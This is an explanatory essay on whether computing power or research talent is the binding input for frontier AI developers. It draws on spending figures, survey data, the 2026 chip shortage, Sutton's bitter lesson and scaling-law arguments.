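# Compute or Talent: What Determines Which AI Developers Lead

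## What does it mean for compute or talent to be the binding input?

Companies that develop large AI models compete mainly with computing power and skilled researchers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and their rivals in the United States and China spend heavily on both. The industry calls the most capable models at a given date, together with their developers, the frontier. People who study the industry disagree about which resource determines who reaches it. The answer matters to governments because they can restrict chip sales far more easily than what engineers know.

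### How developers build a frontier model

Work on a new model starts with experiments. A researcher thinks of a change, such as a new neural network design or a different mix of training text, writes the code, and trains a small model to see whether the change helps. Promising ideas then go through larger trials, because small ones can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale, as quoted in an essay on software progress from the research group Epoch AI. People supply the ideas and interpret the results, and chips run the trials.

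Pretraining is the next stage. The model predicts each next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, while the training software adjusts billions of internal numbers (the parameters) to reduce the error. Researchers call this error the pretraining loss, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it helps them forecast how strong a model will be at the end of the stage. Thousands of chips run for weeks or months. People do much of their work before the run begins, but engineers still have to keep the hardware running and decide what to do when something breaks.

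In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says models learn here to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful and honest assistant, among other things. A reasoning model is one that has learned in this way to work through a problem at length before answering. Chips generate the attempts, while people build the tasks and the graders. That work has become costly, and Epoch AI estimates that data-related spending at OpenAI and Anthropic, including spending on training tasks, is in the billions of dollars.

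Finally, the company serves the model, which means running it for customers. Serving brings in revenue but uses the same chips as research, so an engineer who reduces the compute that serving needs frees chips for experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used more of its compute for research and training than for serving in 2024, then split it about evenly in 2025.

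### Measuring compute

Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, and by extension the chips that supply it. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. According to company figures that a user of the forum LessWrong relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train.

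Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula that turns such a number into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. At 25 percent utilisation, a chip with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second does about 8.9 × 10^17 useful FLOP an hour. A training run of 10^26 FLOP then needs about 112 million chip-hours, which cost about $225 million at $2 each. The run size, peak speed, utilisation and price are all within the ranges that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining.

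Training compute, the compute that goes into one particular model, is a small part of what a leading lab spends. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Some of the remaining spending goes to serving models, and much of the rest goes to research compute, which labs use for experiments and other development work. Companies often report research and training compute together as R&D compute. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only 9.6 percent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so research's share of actual FLOP is probably somewhat lower than its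 share of spending.

Training compute alone can be a misleading measure of how much compute it takes to develop a model. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the total for developing GPT-5 was probably higher, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

The same distinction lies behind a dispute from November 2026. A team from the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively credited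 AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Tadepalli, in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), objected that a company whose researchers had become faster would have a strong incentive to give them more R&D compute. Allowing for that increase, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. Looking only at training compute can therefore miss an effect of compute.

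### Efficiency and talent

A developer can also get more out of the chips it has. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lets a developer reach a given capability with less training compute. Barnett (2025) treats it as one of two ways to raise capability, along with using more compute. Researchers measure the two together as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency over some reference date or developer. If a lab trains on 10^25 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as last year's, its effective compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP relative to last year's methods.

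Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of about tenfold a year for the efficiency gain, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and suggests that better data may account for more of it than better algorithms. The gain from an improvement can also depend on scale, which multiplying compute by a single efficiency factor ignores. In one set of experiments the essay discusses, the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If many improvements behave like that, a lab with few chips gains less from a good idea than a lab with many, and may not notice that the idea is good.

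Talent means the researchers and engineers who design, test and train models. Headcount is easy to measure, but skill is much harder, and pay is a poor proxy for it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts junior research scientists' pay at around $350,000 a year for OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Some of that difference comes from living costs and the local job market rather than skill.

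AI systems now do part of the work of AI research too. Anthropic employees informally report that internal models speed them up about twelvefold (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). A chip that runs an AI research assistant supplies labour as well as calculation, so compute and talent are harder to separate than they were a few years ago.

### The next million dollars

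An input is binding if, given what a lab already has, adding more of it would speed up progress more than adding more of anything else. This definition compares the effect of one more chip with that of one more hire. Ranking chips and people by their total importance would be pointless because a lab needs both to produce anything.

Suppose a lab employs 100 researchers, each able to design and interpret 20 experiments a year. An average experiment takes 25,000 chip-hours, or $50,000 at $2 an hour, and the lab has $60 million a year for research compute. The staff can prepare 2,000 experiments a year, but the lab can afford to run only 1,200, so compute is the binding input. Another million dollars spent on chips would let the lab run 20 more experiments. The same money would hire nearly three junior researchers at $350,000 each, but the 57 experiments they could design would just join the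 800 that the lab already cannot run.

If the same lab had $150 million for research compute, its chips could run 3,000 experiments, but its staff could prepare only 2,000. Another million dollars of chips would sit idle, while three more hires would add 57 experiments. Talent would now be the binding input, even though the researchers were as good as before.

Real research is less rigid than this, and the better investment depends on how good the new hires are. Suppose the hires at the lab with $60 million rewrite the training code so that every experiment needs 2 percent less chip time. The lab can then run about 24 more experiments on the same budget, compared with the 20 it would have gained by spending the money on chips. If the hires save only 1 percent, the lab gains 12 experiments and would have done better to buy the chips.

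The value of an engineer's compute savings also depends on the size of the budget. A 2 percent saving is worth $1.2 million a year to a lab that spends $60 million on compute and $120 million to one that spends $6 billion. Enormous salaries for a few engineers are therefore what one would expect if compute mattered a great deal, so they are weak evidence that talent matters more.

A lab that could freely buy both inputs would move money between them until the last million dollars spent on each brought equal progress. A shortage of one input lasts only if something stops the lab from buying more of it, such as an export ban, a data centre that takes years to build, or a researcher who will not move at any price. Budgets alone don't reveal such obstacles. By Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax spent about $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025. Those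 figures show what MiniMax bought, but not much about which input it would have liked more of.

### Growth, rank and shortage

People arguing about compute and talent often treat three questions as one: what drives the whole field's progress over the years, what explains the ranking of firms at one date, and what a particular firm lacks now. The answers can differ, even for the same firms in the same year.

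Two hypothetical labs, Alder and Birch, train models that are scored on the same test. Every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points, and Alder's better methods add 6 points at any level of compute.

| | Training compute, 2023 | Score, 2023 | Training compute, 2026 | Score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 10^23 FLOP | 40 | 10^26 FLOP | 70 |
| Birch | 10^23 FLOP | 34 | 10^26 FLOP | 64 |

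Both labs gained 30 points in three years, all of it from compute. Across the four models, compute accounts for 96 percent of the variance in scores. But it explains none of the gap between Alder and Birch, because the two labs used equal amounts of compute in each year. Alder leads because of its methods, which raise its score about as much as quadrupling its training compute would.

A lab's binding input can also differ from the source of its lead. Alder may have hundreds of promising ideas but too few chips to test them, in which case compute is its binding input even though its lead owes nothing to compute. Birch may have spare chips but nobody who knows how to prepare the data properly. It is also possible for better methods to drive all of the growth while compute determines the whole ranking, as would happen if every lab published its methods and kept its own fixed stock of chips.

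The same difficulty arises with real data. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025, a period in which the training compute of the top models grew about 5,000-fold. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute, and conclude that developers without superior access to it will probably fall behind. That may well be right, but growth in compute over time cannot establish it. The conclusion is about rank, and rivals whose compute all grew at the same pace would keep their places.

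### The main positions

People who think compute is decisive point out that good techniques usually spread between labs. If two labs adopt the same technique, the one with ten times as many chips keeps its tenfold advantage. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI makes a similar argument and adds that labs with more compute can test more ideas and outbid others for researchers, so compute partly determines where researchers work. Epoch AI accepts that labs with less compute can become several times more efficient through distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. It doubts that this makes up for a tenfold shortage of compute, but doesn't rule it out.

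The opposing view is that talent is the binding input, because money can buy chips but not judgement about how to use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware. *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, named Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek as labs that claim talent, rather than raw compute, as their main advantage. Young labs with few chips have an incentive to make this claim, but established companies behave as if they partly agree. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes rivals hiring from one small pool of researchers who command extraordinary pay.

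Others see compute and talent as complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other, so they decline to choose between them. Tadepalli argues that researchers need compute to learn which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there would be no experiments worth running. People who hold this view still disagree about how much more research extra labour can get from a fixed stock of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this question for the case in which AI systems do the research themselves.

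The last position gives the most weight to organisation. Labs have to decide which experiments get the chips, when to abandon a failing run and whether to share one team's findings with another, and two labs with equal chips and equally gifted staff could do this very differently. Consistent with this, Mertens and colleagues found that among models from the same developers, after allowing for compute and release period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used their compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. Poor decisions could produce that spread, but so could deliberate specialisation, since a model tuned for one purpose may do badly on a general test.

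## How has the balance between compute and researchers changed since 2012?

Compute and talent have each been the scarcer input at different times since 2012. A graduate student could afford the chips behind the 2012 breakthrough, but in the summer of 2026 Anthropic ran an operating loss partly because of what it paid for chips at short notice.

### From two graphics cards to 10^26 FLOP

Histories of modern AI usually start with AlexNet, an image-recognition network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto. It won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. They trained it for five or six days on two Nvidia gaming cards that cost about $500 each. More compute would have helped, because the cards' memory limited the size of the network and the researchers expected better results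 from faster cards. But any rival laboratory could have bought the same cards. Krizhevsky had written his own code to run this kind of network efficiently on them, and few other people had such code.

Hardware was still modest in 2017, when eight researchers at Google introduced the transformer. They trained the larger version of their translation model in three and a half days on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. A well-funded university group could have paid for that run, though perhaps not for all the experiments that preceded it.

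OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 31 authors. They kept almost the same network design as its predecessor, GPT-2, and made it more than a hundred times larger. Training took over 10,000 times as much compute as the transformer had, on a cluster of Nvidia V100 chips that Microsoft provided. While preparing the data, the team tried to remove passages that also appeared in the test questions, but a bug left some of them in. They explained in their paper that retraining the model to fix this would have cost too much.

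OpenAI did not disclose the hardware or training compute of GPT-4 (2023). Its credits list about 280 people, including specialists in data, evaluation and deployment. When one run costs tens of millions of dollars, employing people who can make it work the first time is worth the expense. Part of the team fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error, or loss, from its training compute, to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

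The first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1 (2024), needed only a small further increase in training compute. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that it took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice as much as GPT-4, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and that the added reinforcement learning took relatively little compute. The model's large gains in mathematics and coding came mostly from a new training method and the extra computation it does for each answer.

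The best figures for 2026 are for Anthropic. Most of its Claude models that year took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Anthropic doesn't list a team for each model, but *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports an average cost of $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter. Dividing the $1.7 billion total by that average implies a workforce of about 5,300, including lawyers and salespeople.

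| Model | Year | People credited | Training compute (FLOP) | FLOP per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 3 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 1.6 × 10^17 |
| Transformer, larger version | 2017 | 8 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 2.9 × 10^18 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 280 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| o1 | 2024 | over 200 | 4 × 10^25 (speculative) | under 2 × 10^23 |
| Most Claude models | 2026 | no list | up to 10^26 | unknown |

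The compute figures for AlexNet and GPT-4 are Epoch AI estimates, while those for the transformer and GPT-3 come from their developers. Credit lists are a rough measure of team size, because each developer decides whom to include.

Even so, training compute clearly grew faster than teams did between AlexNet and GPT-4. From AlexNet to GPT-3, compute grew about 670,000-fold while the number of people grew tenfold. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, compute grew 67-fold and the team ninefold, so developers had begun to add people quickly too. Since then, single training runs have grown much more slowly, at least at Anthropic, where the figure of 10^26 FLOP is only about five times the estimate for GPT-4. But Anthropic's total spending on compute is now roughly 90 times the 2023 rate, and nearly all of that growth is outside the training runs in the table.

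### What developers spend on staff and on chips

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Ben Cottier, Robi Rahman and colleagues made an early estimate of how development costs were split between staff and computing. They studied GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, spreading the price of the hardware over its useful life. Staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the total if pay included company shares, and 19 to 33 percent if it did not. Energy accounted for only a few percent, and chips, servers and networking made up the rest.

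Those figures describe individual models and are based on the assumption that experiments and failed runs used at most a few times as much compute as the final run. Later data from OpenAI suggest a larger multiple. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $7 billion on compute in 2024. About $2 billion of that went to serving models, and final training runs accounted for only about $480 million of the rest. If two labs have the same payroll, one that spends ten dollars on R&D compute for every dollar of final training will have a lower staff share than one that spends two or three.

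Company accounts have since replaced some of the estimates. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure that US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), compute and infrastructure expense nearly quadrupled from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion a year later. An amended filing added the third quarter, when employees cost $1.7 billion, as Kabir reports, and compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion. Staff therefore made up about 15 percent of the two combined. At the much smaller MiniMax, staff made up about 25 percent of combined spending on staff and R&D compute in 2025.

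Anthropic's ratio of compute spending to pay overstates how much its research depends on compute, because the compute figure includes the cost of serving customers. Payroll includes people who do no research, which has the opposite effect. If half of the compute spending and two-thirds of the payroll went to research (both made-up proportions), Anthropic would still spend more than four dollars on research compute for each dollar it paid research staff.

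It is tempting to conclude that compute must be what limits Anthropic. But spending shares cannot show that. Suppose 1 percent more staff speeds up progress by *a* percent, and 1 percent more compute speeds it up by *b* percent. If the lab spends *S* on staff and *C* on compute, then:

progress per extra dollar of staff ∝ *a* ÷ *S*

progress per extra dollar of compute ∝ *b* ÷ *C*

Talent is the binding input whenever *a* ÷ *b* is greater than *S* ÷ *C*. For Anthropic's third quarter, *S* ÷ *C* is about 0.17. One percent more staff would have cost $17 million and one percent more compute about $100 million, so hiring would have been the better buy even if the extra staff contributed only a fifth as much to progress as the extra compute. *S* and *C* come from the accounts, but people disagree about *a* and *b*.

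Compute's share of spending also depends on prices. If chip rents double and a lab keeps renting the same number of chips, the share rises although the lab has gained no compute. Economists sometimes estimate *a* and *b* from spending shares, but that works only for a firm that can buy both inputs freely, and in 2026 labs could not get chips when they wanted them.

### What researchers said they lacked

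In 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, surveyed people who work on AI to find out which input was scarce. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey, which used a list of about 31,000 people in the United States who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences or whose LinkedIn profiles showed technical AI jobs in industry. CSET received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, together less than 2 percent of the list. Of those who finished, 274 worked in academia and 120 in industry.

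Ninety percent of respondents called specialised knowledge, talent or skills very or extremely important to their most significant project of the previous five years, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data. These ratings measure each input's total importance, so they are weak evidence of which input limited the projects.

A second question was much more relevant because it concerned how respondents would spend extra money. If the budget of their current or latest project doubled, 52 percent would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers. Around a fifth would start by buying more or better compute, and a similar share would start with data.

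Similarly, respondents had rejected or dropped projects for lack of researchers or data more often than for lack of compute, and 43 percent had never rejected a project because of compute. However, 76 percent had revised a project at least sometimes over the previous two years because they had too little compute. Researchers may also avoid the constraint by choosing projects that a lack of compute or other resources would not block. One respondent did this deliberately and said they had several lifetimes' worth of such projects.

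CSET concluded that talent is in some ways more important than compute for AI research, and that governments cannot use compute as an all-purpose policy tool. This is reasonable for the field as a whole in 2022, even with its survey's low response rate, but it is much harder to apply to frontier labs.

Scale is the main reason. The top category in the survey was projects that used more than 500,000 chip-hours, and so few respondents chose it that the team merged it with the category below for part of the analysis. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 112 million chip-hours at the utilisation assumed earlier, more than 200 times that threshold. Within the sample, the people who used the most compute worried most about getting enough of it and more often put it first when asked how they would spend extra money. Applying that trend to a frontier lab is a large extrapolation, but it suggests that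 compute would be the priority there. Gelles and colleagues wrote that a lack of compute was holding back progress towards more general models, but that it affected only a small minority of researchers.

The survey's date also matters, because it went out some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when labs did not yet need chips to serve hundreds of millions of users. Respondents also expected compute to matter less in future. Fifty-nine percent strongly agreed that it had driven the previous decade's progress, but only 40 percent strongly agreed that it would drive the next decade's, while the figure for better algorithms rose from 31 to 53 percent. CSET presented the survey in 2023 alongside the claim that growth in the computing needs of the largest models was slowing. That claim has held up fairly well for single training runs, judging by Anthropic's, but it was a bad guide to how much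 compute a frontier developer would need in total.

### The chip shortage of 2026

By 2026 demand for chips had outrun supply. Rents for the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose even though older chips normally get cheaper as newer ones arrive. One-year contracts went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to data from the research firm SemiAnalysis in Wallstreetcn's Chinese article *硅谷AI现状*. Rents rose faster in late summer. In South Korea, 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that prices from the trading platform Ornn went from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September, with buyers who could not get newer chips turning to the H100.

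These prices come from different kinds of deal, so they do not form a single series. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares that transaction price, from mid-October, with a median advertised price of $3.53. Chips were inexpensive compared with staff. At the lower price, the average monthly cost of one Anthropic employee would have covered a month's round-the-clock rental of more than 50 H100s.

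Many buyers, though, struggled to get chips at all. Wallstreetcn describes cloud companies asking start-ups for multi-year contracts, with up to 30 percent paid in advance. The shortage also affected researchers at rich companies, and it reportedly contributed to Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, leaving Google for OpenAI.

Labs also sought computing capacity from their competitors. Wallstreetcn reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Meta for capacity and that Meta declined. SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, agreed in May to supply Anthropic with more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter that draws on SpaceX's prospectus. Google, whose Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude, is an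 even larger supplier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists about $161 billion in five-year leases of Google-designed chips through the chipmaker Broadcom, and about $115 billion in commitments to Google's cloud business.

Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter to get capacity quickly, which was about half of its compute bill for the quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to this spending. The company had made an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. By the time it amended its S-1 filing, it had also committed to $895.4 billion of compute. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that the company cannot cancel 70 percent, by value, of the $630 billion in contracts detailed in the first version of the filing.

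A company that accepts a loss to get chips sooner is evidently short of them, but it is less clear that it needs them for research. By Parekh's figures, Anthropic's compute spending fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, so customers were by then paying for a great deal of compute. Some of the extra chips surely went to serving those customers. Still, serving and research use the same chips, so heavy customer demand makes compute scarcer for researchers even if their plans have not changed.

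The shortage showed signs of easing in late November, though not everywhere. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus over the preceding weeks. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that in the week to 28 November, only the newest of the four Nvidia chips it followed became cheaper to rent, while the four-year-old H100 was still getting more expensive.

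## Does the bitter lesson imply that the firm with the most compute leads?

The bitter lesson comes from a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. The essay is about research methods and does not discuss competition between companies, but people who expect the firm with the most chips to win often cite it. The blog post *Rich Sutton’s bitter lesson of AI* (2025), for instance, mentions an article that hailed xAI's Grok 3 model as another win for the bitter lesson. Using the essay to predict which firm will lead requires extra assumptions, and a few of them are doubtful.

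### Sutton's argument

Sutton's main conclusion in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), drawn from 70 years of AI research, is that general methods that exploit computation eventually do best, "by a large margin".

The essay has four main cases. In chess, the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, computation-heavy statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision programs once searched for edges and other hand-designed features. Modern neural networks learn their own features and have little built in beyond convolution, which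 applies the same small filter everywhere in an image.

Sutton sees the same sequence each time. Researchers build what they know into their systems, which helps at first and satisfies them. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who scale up search or learning, the two methods that seem to keep improving no matter how much computation they get.

The reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper. A researcher who assumes a fixed supply will sensibly build in human knowledge, but far more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Sutton's examples unfolded over decades. A company that wants the best model next year is working on a much shorter time scale, where Sutton agrees that built-in knowledge helps.

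### From methods to firms

To conclude that the firm with the most compute leads, one needs an argument like this:

1. In the long run, general methods that exploit computation beat methods built on human knowledge.
2. All the serious competitors have equally good general methods.
3. The firm that has the most compute now will keep a large advantage in compute.
4. With equal methods, that advantage produces a clearly better model.
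5. Therefore, the firm with the most compute leads.

Sutton argues only that general methods are superior. None of his four cases compares two groups that used the same method with different amounts of compute, so they help little in ranking OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all train large neural networks.

Even the claim about methods has critics. A week after the essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere. People still design the network and the training procedure, and they put knowledge into the training data when they collect and label it. Sutton had already conceded Brooks's best-known example, convolution, but the point about data has held up better. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public data and public model designs from 2019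 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. Their runs used at most 10^19 FLOP and fairly easy tests, so the split could differ at the frontier. Still, skilled people choose and clean that data, so even a general method leaves them a lot of work.

Brooks also complained that only very large companies could afford to train many of the new networks, and he saw this as a reason to doubt that this approach to AI was sustainable. The prediction about rich firms is therefore closer to Brooks's view than to Sutton's.

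Assuming that competitors have equally good methods is also risky, because someone has to find the general method first. The essay describes how Go researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search before anyone applied it effectively at scale. A rich lab can make the same mistake, and Sutton suspects that today's labs are making it. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that large language models use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge, since they learn from what people have written. Sutton expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. If Sutton is right, the firm that leads in language models today could be in the position of the chess experts of 1997. Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training, which makes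 the comparison less damning, though labs still apply it to models first trained on human text.

The falling price of computation, on which Sutton's argument rests, partly works against keeping a compute advantage because it helps every buyer. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, and that better algorithms make each unit of computation go 2.8 times as far. With cheaper computation alone, a firm with a tenth of the leader's budget could afford the leader's current compute in about seven years. With the algorithmic gains as well, it would have the same effective compute in about 20 months. The leader will still be ahead by then only if it keeps spending more.

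Computing power doesn't always get cheaper. Chip rental prices rose in 2026, and Brooks had warned in 2019 that Moore's law was slowing. Expensive chips would protect a rich firm's lead for longer, but they would also end the fall in prices that Sutton's argument depends on.

### What a tenfold compute lead buys

Scaling laws give a way to test whether more compute produces a clearly better model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell smoothly as they increased model size, data and compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered. For compute *C*, divided sensibly between model size and data, they fitted:

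*L* = (*C*₀ ÷ *C*)^0.050

Here *C*₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, so a tenfold lead lowers the loss by about 11 percent at any scale.

For a tenfold larger compute budget, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. This advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that model size and text should grow at the same rate. The earlier team had used the same learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments shrink during training, for runs of every length. Their results therefore misrepresented how well shorter runs could do.

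DeepMind tested the new recipe with Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters as its earlier model Gopher and trained on more than four times as much text, for about the same compute. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, over 7 points more than Gopher. Several well-funded developers, including OpenAI with GPT-3, had been training overly large models on too little text. With the right proportions, a developer could reach the same performance with much less compute, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) derives a saving that follows a power law in compute at large scale. But DeepMind published the finding, so the advantage did not last long.

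Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula with a floor:

*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original fit had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published values less accurate. Their corrected values are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

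Compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*. With the best division between *N* and *D*, the loss above the floor then shrinks in proportion to *C*^−0.178, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it. By the same formula, a lab with the right proportions could have matched Gopher's loss with half of Gopher's compute. The formula gives these values at larger scales, well beyond the runs behind it:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
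|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.143 | 1.960 | – |
| 10^25 | 0.095 | 1.912 | 0.048 |
| 10^26 | 0.063 | 1.880 | 0.032 |
| 10^27 | 0.042 | 1.859 | 0.021 |

Increasing compute from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP lowers total loss by 1.7 percent, compared with 11 percent under the 2020 formula. The floor accounts for most of the difference. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds that nearly all studies, including the data of Hoffmann and colleagues, give an exponent of about 0.05 if one leaves out the floor. So the two formulas can describe similar experiments and still give very different estimates of how much a frontier lab gains from ten times the compute.

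### The meek models argument

Gundlach and colleagues take the floor seriously and argue that it will eventually erase most of a rich developer's advantage. They compare a leader whose investment grows 3.57-fold a year with a "meek" developer that never spends more than $1,000 on a model. Both benefit from the same cheaper hardware and better algorithms, so effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year for the meek developer and 14-fold for the leader. If both start at *C*₀, the gap in loss after *t* years is:

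gap = *A* × (3.92^*t* × *C*₀)^−α − *A* × (14^*t* × *C*₀)^−α

They use *A* = 1070 and α = 0.155, and take $1,000 to buy 10^20 FLOP at the start. This gives:

| Years | Leader's compute advantage | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6-fold | 0.12 |
| 3 | 46-fold | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580-fold | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000-fold | 0.09 |
| 15 | 200 million-fold | 0.03 |

The gap grows for a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader's compute advantage keeps growing rapidly. With an exponent close to the one from 2020, the gap peaks after about ten years. If a rival always has a tenth of the leader's compute, the gap shrinks from the start. Under the corrected formula, it falls from 0.048 when the leader trains on 10^25 FLOP to 0.021 when the leader reaches 10^27.

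This is a good argument against expecting a compute lead to produce an ever wider gap in loss. It is less convincing as a forecast about firms, mainly because it assumes everyone gets the same algorithmic improvements at the same time. The leader may keep its best improvements secret, and improvements that work better at larger scale, as the transformer did, give more help to the lab with the bigger budget.

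Recent data from OpenAI also seem to depart from steady progress along a fixed curve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of the company's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied the research it had accumulated in that time and used compute it had not yet exploited. If this plausible guess is right, having the compute was not enough until OpenAI's researchers could use it.

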